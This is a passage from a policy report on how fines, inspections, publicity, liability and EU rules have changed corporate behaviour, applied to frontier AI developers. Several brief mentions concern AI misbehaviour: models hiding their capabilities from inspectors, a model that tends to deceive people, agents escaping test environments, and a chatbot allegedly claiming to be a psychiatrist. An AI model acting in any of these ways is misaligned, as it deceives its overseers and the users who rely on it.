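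Publicity can spread the effect of a penalty further. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, began sending local media and trade publications a press release about every violation that brought a fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). Workplaces fined just below and just above the cut-off had probably behaved about equally badly, but only those above it got a press release.

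Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cut-off to measure the effect of the publicity. When OSHA publicised a violation, other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. This number also depends on the estimated effect of an ordinary inspection. If that effect were half as large, the number would be 420.

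Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association notes in its summary of the paper that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might make press releases less effective. Frontier developers may be more exposed to such reactions than most employers, because rivals would gladly hire their researchers. But if every large developer has had similar incidents, researchers upset by a safety failure may have no more careful developer to join. A regulator's announcement would also have to contain something new. Because journalists cover these companies every day, an announcement would probably matter most for failures that only an inspector could have found.

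### Inspections and repeat offenders

California's workplace safety agency chooses some workplaces for inspection at random, so researchers can study the effects of inspections almost as they would in a randomized trial. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The team found no detectable harm to the firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

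The inspections therefore seem to have raised the care level without changing the activity level. Random selection makes this stronger causal evidence than most research on enforcement. The result for jobs and sales is less certain, since a sample of this size could miss a small decline. The 9% reflects the whole inspection process, including any citations and fines, and not only the inspector's advice.

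Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a later study by the same three researchers of a federal programme that targeted workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. In 2023 they reported that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a 9% reduction.

The Californian firms each had a single plant, according to Harvard's summary of the study, and many probably had little safety expertise of their own. An experienced factory inspector knows that a saw needs a guard. Inspections would work as well on AI developers only if officials knew which precautions reduce the danger and could check whether the company had taken them. Officials could plausibly do this for access controls or a sealed test environment, which rely on established engineering, but they would find it much harder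 to judge whether a model is hiding what it can do.

A regulator that deals with the same firm repeatedly can also start with mild penalties and increase them if violations continue. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels plants that keep breaking air pollution rules "high priority violators" and subjects them to high fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modelled how the threat of these fines affects when plants invest in cleaner equipment, using data on 107,705 plants, according to a summary by Figueiredo. They estimated that if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage the same, the EPA would have to raise total fines by 519%.

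Suppose keeping an old filter saves a plant $50,000 a year. If the fine is a flat $30,000, the plant keeps the filter and pays the fine every year. If the first fine is $5,000 and every later one is $100,000, the plant replaces the filter after the first fine, so the regulator gets a cleaner plant while collecting only $5,000.

Nobody has observed the EPA without its escalating penalties, so the 164% and 519% estimates depend on the model's assumptions about the cost of cleaner equipment and how far ahead managers plan. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

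Escalating penalties work only when a company can repeat a violation without causing a disaster the first time. They would suit late incident reports, missing logs and poor monitoring of agents. New York and Illinois already set a higher maximum for later violations, but an increase from $1 million to $3 million makes no difference where obeying the rule costs $100 million. The threat of the harshest penalty also has to be credible. The EPA can shut one plant among thousands without causing a shortage, but a regulator might not be able to do the same with one of five AI companies.

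### Penalties alone and in combination

Reviews that pool many studies are less encouraging about penalties. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime, defined broadly to include any conduct by a company that the law punishes. Neither laws nor penalties alone had a significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect in some types of study but not others. Only studies of several measures together found a consistent effect, on both companies and individuals.

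*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and longer review by the same team, gives the size of these effects. The table shows its averages for companies, from studies that compared them at a single point in time. The averages are on a correlation scale, where 0 means no relationship, 1 means a perfect one, and a positive number means less offending.

| Measure | Estimates pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
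|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties alone | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy alone | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

A second group of eight estimates compared companies with and without a given regulatory policy and found a large deterrent effect. Two estimates that followed companies over time found slightly more offending after penalties, though this could be chance.

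Of the two averages, only the one for combined measures is distinguishable from zero. But the two intervals overlap almost entirely, so these figures don't show that a combination works better than a penalty. Both effects are also small. A correlation of 0.114 accounts for just over 1% of the variation in offending.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site, rates these strategies "Ineffective" based on the 2014 review. That goes too far, at least for penalties, because the pooled studies can't show whether penalties work. The interval for penalties includes a slight increase in offending, but also a reduction larger than the average for combined measures.

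Flaws in these studies could bias the results in either direction. Simpson and colleagues found that the least rigorous studies tended to report more deterrence, which suggests that the average estimates are too high. But a study that doesn't account for regulators' focus on the worst companies will understate deterrence. In Shimshack and Ward's simplest regression, mills that had received a formal order later committed more violations than other mills. The link disappeared once Shimshack and Ward accounted for how regulators choose their targets. A study that compares punished and unpunished companies under the same regulator will also miss the deterrent effect on the unpunished companies, which was nearly the whole effect among the paper mills.

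Experts disagree about how much weight the reviews deserve. 3ie, which assesses public policy research, lists low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues and high confidence in Simpson and colleagues, although largely the same people wrote both. The criminologist John Braithwaite, whose work on regulation influenced the team's recommendations, wrote in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) that the team had been commendably diligent, and predicted that other scholars of corporate crime would be surprised by how many useful studies it had found. He accepted that the studies had limits for most of the tests.

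Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend a mixture of measures, including consistent inspections with some cooperation or education for the industry. For a mixture to help with AI developers, each measure would have to make up for a weakness in another. For instance, inspectors could use incident reports to decide where to look, and their inspections could produce the evidence for a fine. The EU already has such a mixture of powers, but it would be unwise to expect them to have the average effect, because the average covers such different offences and companies that it may not describe any of them well.

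### When liability makes products safer

The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers that expected different liability costs. Higher costs were associated with more product innovation when they were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the average level, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, so a firm that would have spent 4% of its sales on research spent 4.6%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the growing number of lawsuits at the time that blamed a product's design.

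Because the comparison is mainly between industries, some other feature of high-liability industries could explain part of the result. A toolmaker that does more research to avoid lawsuits will probably make safer products, but a frontier AI developer's research also creates the risk. An extra 15% could pay for better containment or for a more capable model, and liability would help only if it directed the money towards containment. Expected damages would also have to stay in the moderate range, and it isn't clear that they would. Ordinary suits cost developers little compared with their revenue, while a catastrophe could cost more than they own.

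Research on medical devices offers better evidence on cause and effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, checked their findings against changes that made lawsuits more or less likely for reasons unrelated to a company's plans. Lawsuits affected how much companies innovated and what kinds of product they worked on, and seem to have led them to develop safer devices. According to a Cato Institute brief based on the paper, also titled *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), innovation fell only temporarily and only in the product categories involved in the suits, and patenting did not decline.

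Similarly, suits over companion chatbots might make those chatbots safer, or briefly discourage new ones, without affecting models that write software. That would require the fault to be specific to one product. A pacemaker and an artificial hip have separate designs, but a developer may build its chatbot and its coding agent on the same model. If the fault is in the filter that screens a teenager's conversations, the company can fix the filter alone. If the model itself tends to deceive people, a suit over one product could affect every product built on it. Medical device makers also need official clearance for most risky products, and Galasso and Luo find that safety regulation and liability affect each other. The results may therefore differ in an industry where no regulator approves products before release.

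Viscusi is more sceptical of liability in general. In the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, he argues that courts make excessive and unpredictable awards and handle uncertainty badly, and that this most affects new products with uncertain risks. If he is right, liability could affect frontier AI more than older industries. But unpredictable awards give a company little reason to choose one precaution over another, and could discourage new safety tools as much as dangerous models.

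### When companies give up an activity

Medical implants provide the clearest evidence that liability can reduce an activity. Patients sued a small company called Vitek after its jaw implants failed, and it went bankrupt in 1990. The patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the Teflon in the implants. Large suppliers faced heavy legal costs over materials that earned them very little, and several stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

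In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied how innovation in medical implants changed after liability risk rose for the suppliers of implant materials, compared with innovation in technologies that had not faced this increase. They found that the increase had a "large and negative" effect on implant innovation but no significant effect on the number of polymer patents. Liability therefore held back implant makers through their suppliers, whether or not anyone had sued the implant makers. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most liability suits over implants.

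A supplier that earned $100,000 a year from implants and expected $1 million a year in legal costs would leave the market even if it expected to win every case.

Chip makers and cloud companies are the nearest equivalents in AI, since victims might sue them if a laboratory that couldn't pay the damages caused a disaster. But the implant result would carry over only if these suppliers earned so little from AI that it wasn't worth the legal risk. The largest ones depend on AI for much of their growth, so this isn't true of them. It might be true of a website that distributes downloadable models for free, or a general insurer that does very little AI business. Pressure on suppliers could therefore reduce the spread of open models well before it slowed the largest developers.

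Viscusi gives two examples of companies that dropped products because of liability costs. G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over a contraceptive device, then withdrew it because annual sales were only $11 million. Liability insurance for American makers of private aircraft eventually averaged $100,000 per plane, which Viscusi says led Cessna to stop production. These examples illustrate the effect of liability but don't estimate its size, and small-aircraft makers had other troubles at the time. Still, Cessna resumed making small piston planes after Congress limited lawsuits over older aircraft in 1994, which suggests that liability was an important part of its decision to stop.

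Searle's legal costs equalled nearly 14% of the product's sales. The same share of Anthropic's sales would be about $4.4 billion a year, based on the figure of $32.6 billion a year used earlier. Anthropic's one-time copyright settlement of $1.5 billion was about a third of that amount.

Regulation can also affect how much firms produce and where. Shimshack and Ward cite research finding that steel mills were more likely to close if they expected heavy enforcement, and that firms put a smaller share of their production in states with strict environmental rules. The American steel industry was shrinking at the time, so many mills had little profit to protect. Frontier developers expect enormous growth, and an enforcement cost that would close an old steel mill would hardly affect their plans. The second finding is about production moving between states, which need not reduce the total. For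 AI, it matters mainly for rules that a developer can escape by training its models elsewhere.

### From common injuries to rare disasters

Workplace injuries and excess pollution happen often enough for researchers to count them, but AI disasters don't. If each of five developers had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, together they would cause one every 200 years on average. No experiment could show whether inspections had reduced that rate by 9%. Researchers would instead have to count lesser events, such as AI agents escaping from a test environment, and assume that whatever prevents those also prevents disasters.

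A fall in minor incidents does not always mean that the risk of a disaster has fallen. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Injuries such as slips and falls usually have different causes from explosions, so their rate was a poor measure of that risk. An AI regulator that rewarded developers for reporting fewer minor incidents could make the same mistake, so it would need to know which incidents have the same causes as a disaster. Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on the same knowledge.

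The small number of developers causes a different problem. An occasional manager who ignores every fine hardly changes the average across 217 paper mills. But if there are only five developers, one chief executive who is convinced that the company must win could account for most of the remaining danger, even if the other four respond as the mills did. Regulators would do better to study each company closely than to rely on an average response.

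The firms in most of these studies also had little to gain from a single violation. A mill that exceeds its limit for a month saves some treatment costs or produces a little more paper but gets no lasting lead over other mills, whereas a developer that skips a three-month delay may keep customers for years. This evidence is therefore most relevant to duties that cost a developer little compared with what the model earns, such as reporting incidents, keeping logs and securing test environments. It is less relevant to a rule that would require a developer to give up its lead, because the incentive to protect a lead hardly existed in those industries.

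## Evidence from large technology companies

Google and Meta are frontier developers and the two largest sellers of online advertising, and regulators have punished them repeatedly over search, advertising and privacy. They had dominant positions to protect and enough cash to pay almost any fine. Their record is therefore better evidence than that of paper mills for how a rich AI developer might respond, although it consists of a handful of cases.

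### What Europe's privacy law changed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies collect and use personal data about people in the EU. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Many studies compare how European and American firms changed after that date, a method called difference-in-differences. If European activity fell by 10% while American activity rose by 5%, economists using this method would attribute the gap of about 15 percentage points to the law.

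In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to show that, after the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less than comparable American firms. They estimate that the law made data 22% more expensive but raised firms' total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because most firms spend little on data. Frontier developers depend on data much more heavily, so the same increase would probably raise their total costs by more.

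How long the cuts lasted seems to have depended on enforcement. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which outside vendors, such as advertising and audience-measurement firms, more than 27,000 websites connected visitors to throughout 2018. A week after the deadline, sites used 15% fewer vendors, and three quarters of that drop came within two days around the deadline. By the end of the year, overall vendor use was back at its earlier level. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have cut vendors in expectation of fines and added them back when none came. But vendor use had been growing for over a decade, so it could still have been lower than it would have been without the regulation. Use of advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinised most, was still 6% lower in December.

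Tracking inside phone apps changed even less. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig et al., 2021) found that the average app on Google's store sent data to about as many tracking companies in 2020 as in 2017. About 70% of apps sent data to such companies the first time a user opened them, and less than 10% asked for the consent the law requires. The paper attributes this to a lack of enforcement. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) found that weekly visits across 6,387 websites were 4.9% lower after three months and 10% lower after 18 months. The decline deepened with enforcement rather than with the compliance deadline.

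Websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A company with €1 billion in revenue, 2% of it from the EU, earns €20 million there but risks a €40 million fine. The AI Act also bases its fines on worldwide turnover, so it could have the same effect on a developer with few European customers.

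### Who bore the cost

The websites that dropped vendors mostly kept the biggest ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17% in the week after the deadline. Google and Facebook gained the most, although their data collection worried regulators most. The rise in concentration also faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer the largest developer if it thought a smaller one was more likely to break the rules.

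Investors became more reluctant to fund young European companies after the GDPR took effect. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, examined deals from 2014 to 2019 and found that European technology ventures completed 26.1% fewer deals per month, relative to American ventures. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2016, which makes the law a plausible cause. The drop was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data and about 30% for those up to three years old, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

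Part of this gap may be investment that moved from Europe to the United States. If each starts with 100 deals a month and investors shift ten from Europe to the United States, Europe loses 10% of its deals but ends up with 18% fewer than the United States. European deals also fell sharply relative to countries outside both regions, so this shift is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors led 20.6% fewer European deals, while the 13% decline in deals by European investors could have been due to chance. Distant investors probably found it harder to judge what the new rules would cost.

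The most dramatic and most disputed estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2% (95% confidence interval about 30% to 60%, calculated from the paper's standard error). The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage. The drop in new apps mattered more, because the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations also fell by 40%. Using a model of what users value, the paper estimates that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually fall by about a third.

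Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, argue that Google itself removed many of these apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and the number in its store fell by more than 116,000 in one day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store lost no comparable share of its apps. Janßen and colleagues concede that they have no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. In their data, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared within a year, while the share ranged from 37.7% to 50% across six countries outside the EU.

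The estimate for new apps is more convincing than the one for departures. The number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain, and one in 11 German developers in a survey said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. But something else could have reduced new apps on both stores. If the estimate is roughly right, the law reduced small developers' activity far more than large developers'. A frontier developer could spread the same compliance costs over billions in revenue.

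### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook not to mislead users about their control over their data. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million people through a quiz app. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order, a violation for which it could seek a fine. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy penalty worldwide.

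Facebook's shares rose by 1.8% on 12 July 2019, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FTC had approved the settlement. The rise added about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the $5 billion fine. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the size was no surprise, and the settlement left its advertising business intact.

The fine came with a 20-year order on how Facebook manages privacy. The company had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, and let an outside assessor check its work. It had 30 days to report any incident that exposed the data of 500 or more users. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers had to certify regularly that it was obeying the order, and a false statement could bring civil and criminal penalties. Facebook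 also had to stop targeting ads with phone numbers that people had supplied for account security.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did nothing to change the business model that had led to the violations, since Facebook could still collect as much data as before and decide how to use it. The settlement also released the company and its executives from a broad range of possible claims.

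Meta later said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, which would exceed the fine. It is unclear how much of that it would have spent anyway. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the assessor had found gaps in the programme and that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could contact in Messenger Kids, a chat app. The FTC proposed barring Meta from profiting from minors' data, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme complied. Meta denied the allegations and called the proposal a political stunt. The order therefore seems to have changed Meta's internal procedures much more than the amount of data it used, though it gave the FTC a way to reopen the case instead of starting a new one.

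### What a share price can reveal

Economists measure investors' reaction to a fine with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved with the rest of the market that day and subtract that from how they did move:

**abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

The estimated loss is the abnormal return, the part of the change in share price not explained by the market, multiplied by the company's market value. On 27 June 2017, when the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion ($2.7 billion), shares in its parent, Alphabet, fell by about 2.5% and the Nasdaq index fell by 1.6%. If Alphabet normally moved in step with the index, the abnormal return was −0.9%, or about $6 billion. But the shares often moved by 1% on days without important news, so a fall of that size could easily be chance.

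Prices also reflect only the surprising part of an announcement. Suppose investors had thought there was a 60% chance that Facebook would only have to pay $5 billion, and a 40% chance that it would also have to accept limits on advertising worth another $25 billion. They would have expected to lose

**0.6 × $5 billion + 0.4 × $30 billion = $15 billion**

When investors learned that Facebook only had to pay the fine, its market value would have risen by $10 billion, as it did. The probabilities in this example are invented, but they show that a rise in the share price doesn't prove that the case cost the company nothing. Investors may have taken most of the loss earlier. Facebook lost more than $35 billion in value on the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica story, and some of that loss must have come from fear of what regulators would do.

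Studies of many companies can average out daily noise in share prices. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British financial firms in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). Regulators typically disclosed a case only after finishing it, so investors learned about the misconduct and the penalty together. Firms that had wronged customers or investors suffered reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine, on top of the fine itself. Firms that had harmed third parties suffered no such loss. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found a similar result for pollution in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), with companies' market losses about the size of the legal penalties.

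For AI developers, these results support Weil's argument that liability matters most where the victims aren't customers.

An event study doesn't measure deterrence directly, either, because it estimates how much shareholders lost, not what managers did next or whether competitors became more careful. For the largest developers, it may not detect even the shareholders' loss, since a $1 billion fine on a company worth $2 trillion would be far too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements in the share price.

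### Google's cases in Europe

The Commission fined Google in 2017 for placing its own comparison-shopping service at the top of search results while pushing rival services down. It ordered equal treatment, and Google responded by letting rivals bid for the advertising slots that its own service used. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services in EU search*, a later Commission decision found that ads leading to a comparison site, instead of directly to a shop, filled only an insignificant fraction of those slots. PPC Land also reports that a Stockholm court found that the abuse had never stopped and awarded damages to Klarna Technologies in a judgment worth about £950 million, nearly half the original fine.

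In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for requiring phone makers to install its search app and browser if they wanted its app store. Google began licensing the apps separately in Europe, for a fee, and later showed users of new phones a menu of search engines. Years later, it still handled well over 90% of European mobile searches. A court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022, and Google lost its final appeal on 2 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026).

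The EU's Digital Markets Act was meant to be quicker. It bans the largest platforms from a list of practices, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that a practice harmed anyone. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for stopping app developers from freely directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

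Even so, the search violation had lasted about 28 months by then. Google made some changes when the rule took effect in March 2024, and said in its 2025 and 2026 compliance reports that those were enough. Google and the Commission met ten times on the subject, according to PPC Land. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about €1 billion a day in 2025. The violation was profitable despite the fine if favouring its own services earned Google more than about €16 million a month in extra profit.

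The law allowed a fine of up to 10% of turnover, or about €36 billion. The Commission chose 0.13%, partly because this was one of its first decisions under the new rules. Nairametrics' *EU fines Google $1 billion under landmark Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the two fines bring Google's total for anti-competitive conduct in Europe to €10.38 billion. This total equals about 11 days of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. It apparently leaves out a €1.49 billion advertising fine from 2019, which a court annulled in 2024.

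The order that came with the fines may matter more. Google had 60 days to comply, after which the Commission could charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €49 million a day. At the maximum rate, 18 days of non-compliance would cost as much as both fines combined. Before the decision, Google had begun testing new ways of presenting shopping, hotel and flight results, and had changed its terms for app developers. The Commission called the search tests "substantial progress". The timing of these changes suggests that Google was responding to the approaching decision, after two years in which meetings alone had achieved little.

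### Meta's advertising model

Meta had more at stake in its dispute over consent, because personalised advertising provides nearly all its revenue. When the GDPR took effect, the company wrote personalised ads into its terms of service and argued that it needed users' data to fulfil its contract with them. Privacy campaigners filed complaints the same day. In January 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €390 million and gave it three months to find a lawful basis for the ads.

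Meta then claimed a "legitimate interest" in using the data, which allowed it to continue unless users objected. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German case that this interest did not justify personalised advertising without consent. Norway's regulator banned the practice in Norway ten days later and began fining Meta one million kroner a day in August (about $100,000, or 23 seconds of Meta's revenue). European regulators extended the ban to the European Economic Area in October.

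In November 2023, Meta began asking European users to accept personalised ads or pay at least €9.99 a month for a version without ads. The European Commission decided in April 2025 that this choice broke the Digital Markets Act and fined Meta €200 million. By then Meta had cut the price and added a free version whose ads were less personalised. It later agreed to offer users, from January 2026, a clearer choice between full personalisation and ads that use less of their data.

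After nearly eight years, Meta had changed its product, although the fines were tiny. It could no longer defend its old model in court, and each replacement led to a new order. The change could also cost Meta much more than the fines. The affected region provided 16% of Meta's revenue in 2024, or about $26 billion. If the new options cut that by 5%, Meta would lose $1.3 billion a year, roughly six times the 2025 fine. The result still fell well short of what campaigners wanted, because Meta can show personalised ads to everyone who agrees.

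A rule Apple introduced in 2021 shows how much such a restriction can cost when it applies everywhere. The rule required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple imposed it without a court's involvement, and Meta had no one to appeal to. Meta estimated that the rule would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion, twice its FTC fine.

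### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

Companies sometimes respond to European law by keeping a product out of Europe. In some cases a regulator had intervened, while in others the main evidence that the law was the reason is the company's own statement.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Evidence that law was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, about two months after its wide international release | Ireland's regulator said Google had not given it enough information |
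| Meta's Threads | Arrived in December 2023, five months late | Meta cited regulatory uncertainty, but no regulator had blocked the app |
| Meta AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | Ireland's regulator had asked Meta not to train on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold them | Meta cited an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, but faced no order |
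| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months late | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, but faced no order |

The best example of a delay making a company more careful is the European launch of Google's chatbot, Bard. Google gave users more information and better controls before the launch, and agreed to report to the Irish regulator three months after it. Regulators achieved this without a fine because Google wanted to release Bard in Europe and they could make the release harder.

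A company's explanation can be true even without an order. Apple had real duties to make its features work with competitors' devices, and a company can reasonably wait when it doesn't know what a new law requires. But withholding a popular feature puts pressure on legislators, so companies have a reason to exaggerate. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took Apple's announcement as an admission that the features would restrict competition.

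Google made a similar claim about the 2026 search decision. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said it was having to "strip away real-time Search features Europeans love", such as instant hotel prices, Nairametrics reports. The law requires equal treatment, and losing such features is one way to provide it. According to PPC Land, the Commission's order lets Google either remove the special treatment or give rival services the same prominence.

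The companies released all five products in the table outside Europe first, and four eventually reached Europe in some form. Nothing suggests that the companies trained fewer models because of the delays.

### Fines as a cost of doing business

Critics of these cases say large companies treat fines as a routine expense. The table compares each fine with the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year.

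| Case | Fine | Share of revenue | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Facebook, 2019 | $5 billion | 9% | Internal privacy reviews and oversight |
| EU and Google, Android, 2018 | €4.34 billion | 4% | Contracts with phone makers, and a menu of search engines |
| EU and Google, shopping, 2017 | €2.42 billion | 3% | Access to advertising slots for rivals |
| Ireland and Meta, 2023 | €390 million | 0.4% | Legal basis for ads, then a paid version without them |
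| EU and Meta, 2025 | €200 million | 0.1% | A clearer option to see less personalised ads |

As the critics say, none of these companies had trouble paying, and Google kept breaking similar rules after paying billions. The largest fine left Facebook's business model intact, while two of the smallest came with orders that changed Meta's main source of revenue. Five cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit the earlier calculations, in which losing access to a market cost a developer far more than the maximum fine.

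Regulators still need fines, because a company that expected no penalty for ignoring an order would have little reason to obey it. A finding of guilt can also expose a company to other costs, such as Klarna's damages. Under the Digital Markets Act, the maximum fine doubles to 20% of turnover if a company commits a similar violation within eight years. For Alphabet that would be about €71 billion, though such a fine seems unlikely given that the Commission chose 0.13% the first time.

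The orders that worked concerned things outsiders could see. Anyone in Europe can open Instagram and check whether it offers a choice of ads, and a rival hotel site can measure where Google places it in the results. Checking compliance with an order about how a developer trains its models would require inspectors with access to the company. Developers might also resist such an order much more strongly because it could threaten their lead, whereas Google and Meta could obey these orders without giving up theirs in search or social media.

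## How AI developers have responded

There are few cases from AI itself, and they have no comparison group, because every large developer faced similar pressure at about the same time. Researchers can still check the order of events, what each company said, and what else could explain a change in its behavior.

The table grades the evidence that legal pressure caused each response. The pressure is a documented cause if the company or a court record gives it as a reason. It is a plausible cause if it came first and the company had reason to react to it, but something else could also explain the response. The response is a coincidence if it came before the pressure, or if the company would very probably have done the same anyway.

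| Response | Legal pressure | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s, 2025 | Regulators' questions, wrongful-death suits | Documented for regulators, plausible for suits |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT, 2025 | A wrongful-death suit | Plausible |
| Anthropic starts buying books instead of pirating them, 2024 | Fear of copyright liability | Documented |
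| Anthropic pays $1.5 billion and destroys its pirated copies, 2025 | A copyright suit | Documented |
| Most large developers sign the EU's Code of Practice, 2025 | The AI Act | Documented for signing, plausible for safer practice |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, 2026 | Investigations and possible liability | Plausible |
| The same pauses | Florida's motion and the lawsuits after it | Coincidence |
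| OpenAI shelves a new model, 2026 | Possible liability | Plausible, on thin evidence |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone, 2026 | State fines for breaking a published framework | Probably coincidence |

A documented cause may not be the real one, because companies choose which reasons to give. A company defending a lawsuit would rather not admit that the lawsuit showed it what to fix, so the grades probably overstate the influence of regulators slightly and understate that of plaintiffs.

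### Chatbots and teenagers

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia filed a wrongful-death suit against the company after her 14-year-old son, who had formed a deep attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced changes the same day to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots. Such changes take more than a day to build, so the company must have been working on them already, perhaps because it expected to be sued.

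The larger change came a year later, on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. By then it faced several lawsuits, and the FTC was asking seven companies how their chatbots affect children, according to Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). California had passed a chatbot law that month, and two senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens from speaking* (2025) reports that the company's statement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but not the lawsuits. These pressures came at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the decision.

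The ban affected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users but may have cost the company very little. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites figures 404 Media took from a court declaration. If teenagers used the service and spent as much as everyone else, losing two million of them would have saved $1 million a month in computing and cost at most about $0.5 million in revenue. A developer that made a profit on each user would have had more reason to resist.

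Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, objected that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", since adults are susceptible too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The ban also didn't end the lawsuits. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, on terms that weren't immediately available. Kentucky sued the same month. Pennsylvania sued in May after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

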